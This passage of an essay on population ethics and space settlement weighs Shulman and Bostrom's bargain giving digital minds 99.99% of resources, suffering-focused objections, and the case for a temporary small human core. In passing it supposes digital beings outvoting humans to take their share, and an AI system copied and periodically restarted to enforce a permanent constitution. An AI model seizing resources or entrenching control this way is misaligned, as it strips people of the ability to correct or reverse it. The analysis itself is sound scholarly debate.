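Shulman and Bostrom propose such a bargain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Humans get 0.01% of all resources, and digital beings that gain far more welfare from them get 99.99%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital beings everything. They think it may also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves, because total resources would be so large. If 10²² stars are reachable, a 0.01% share would give each member of a core of 10 million a hundred billion stars.

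The bargain works best for views on which only the humans' own share matters, such as many person-affecting views. On the average view, everyone else's welfare matters too. If the humans have a welfare of 100 and the far more numerous digital beings have 60, the average falls to about 60 however much the humans keep.

Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed AI can be conscious. If it can't, 99.99% of the resources benefit nobody, and the future's value depends on what humans do with the rest. The humans' 10¹⁸ stars could support about 10²⁸ biological people at a time, far more than the settled future has. But if humans chose to keep their population at 10 million, the result would be the reference core surrounded by machines that aren't conscious.

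Raising the human share from 0.01% to 1% would reduce the value on the total view by about 1% if the digital beings were conscious, and would make room for 100 times as many people if they weren't. The larger share seems worth choosing, since specialists and AI researchers in the surveys put the chance that no machine will ever feel anything at 10% or more.

People with suffering-focused views have more reason to refuse the bargain, since suffering is just as bad in someone else's share. If the digital beings had 10⁴⁵ lives and one in 10²⁰ were unbearable, there would be 10²⁵ unbearable lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on some of these views, settling space might be a catastrophe however people divided it, and the best outcome might be to leave most of it empty. Shulman and Bostrom would add measures to prevent extremely bad lives, even if these left humans somewhat worse off. That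 would make the bargain more attractive on views that merely give suffering extra weight, but not on views on which any risk of an unbearable life is unacceptable.

The bargain also has to last. The digital beings could vastly outnumber humans once they exist, and equal votes would let them take the humans' share. They might also have a strong moral claim to that share, since they would gain more from it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating mostly happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. They compare the humans' privileges to the expensive protection people already give white rhinos and the British royal family. But they recognise that it may be wrong to design minds to consent, just as many people would object to parents engineering their children's loyalties.

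### Staying small for now

Since the disagreement may not last, the core could also stay small for a while and decide later whether to expand. Even on the total view, a 10,000-year pause would lose very little of the value of a billion-year future, and on views with a low ceiling it would lose almost none. People who mainly want to prevent suffering would prefer a small population to a large one in the meantime, even if they would rather have no population at all. Waiting would also give people time to find out whether machines can feel, which could determine whether the bargain is worth making.

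This makes a temporary core much easier to defend than a permanent one. It also fits the aim MacAskill calls "viatopia" in *Better Futures* (2025), a state in which existential risk is low, many moral outlooks can flourish and many possible futures remain open. To keep options open, he suggests delaying widespread space settlement and requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system. He also recommends that major new laws expire unless renewed, perhaps every 20 years. The countries that created Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones nine years later. However, groups might waste enormous resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal.

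A pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could have a highly capable AI system enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in many places, and periodically restart the original to check that later versions still interpreted the text as it did. A population limit enforced this way could outlast everyone who wanted it. People who live forever could also keep the policy in place, and parents who could choose their children's preferences might raise generations that never wanted the population to grow.

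Even a modest hold on power could become permanent if each period of control helped secure a longer one. Suppose the core has a 10% chance of abandoning its limit in the first decade. If that chance stays the same in later decades, the limit has less than a one in 30,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the chance halves every decade, the limit has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The chance that later generations will abandon the limit therefore depends on how much control earlier generations have over them.

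Expansion may be even harder to reverse, since the first groups to settle the stars could probably keep them. A civilisation that came to regret expanding might be unable to recall its settlers, and it could not painlessly undo the lives it had created. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait, as long as nobody else settles the stars first.

To prevent that, the core could send unconscious machines to claim the stars while it decided. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to launch small spacecraft at close to the speed of light towards every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. On arrival, they could build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive instructions. Less would then be lost by waiting, but whoever controlled the machines would have nearly all the resources anyone will ever have. The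 choice would stay open only if the machines would still hand those resources over and the people sending the instructions could still change their minds.
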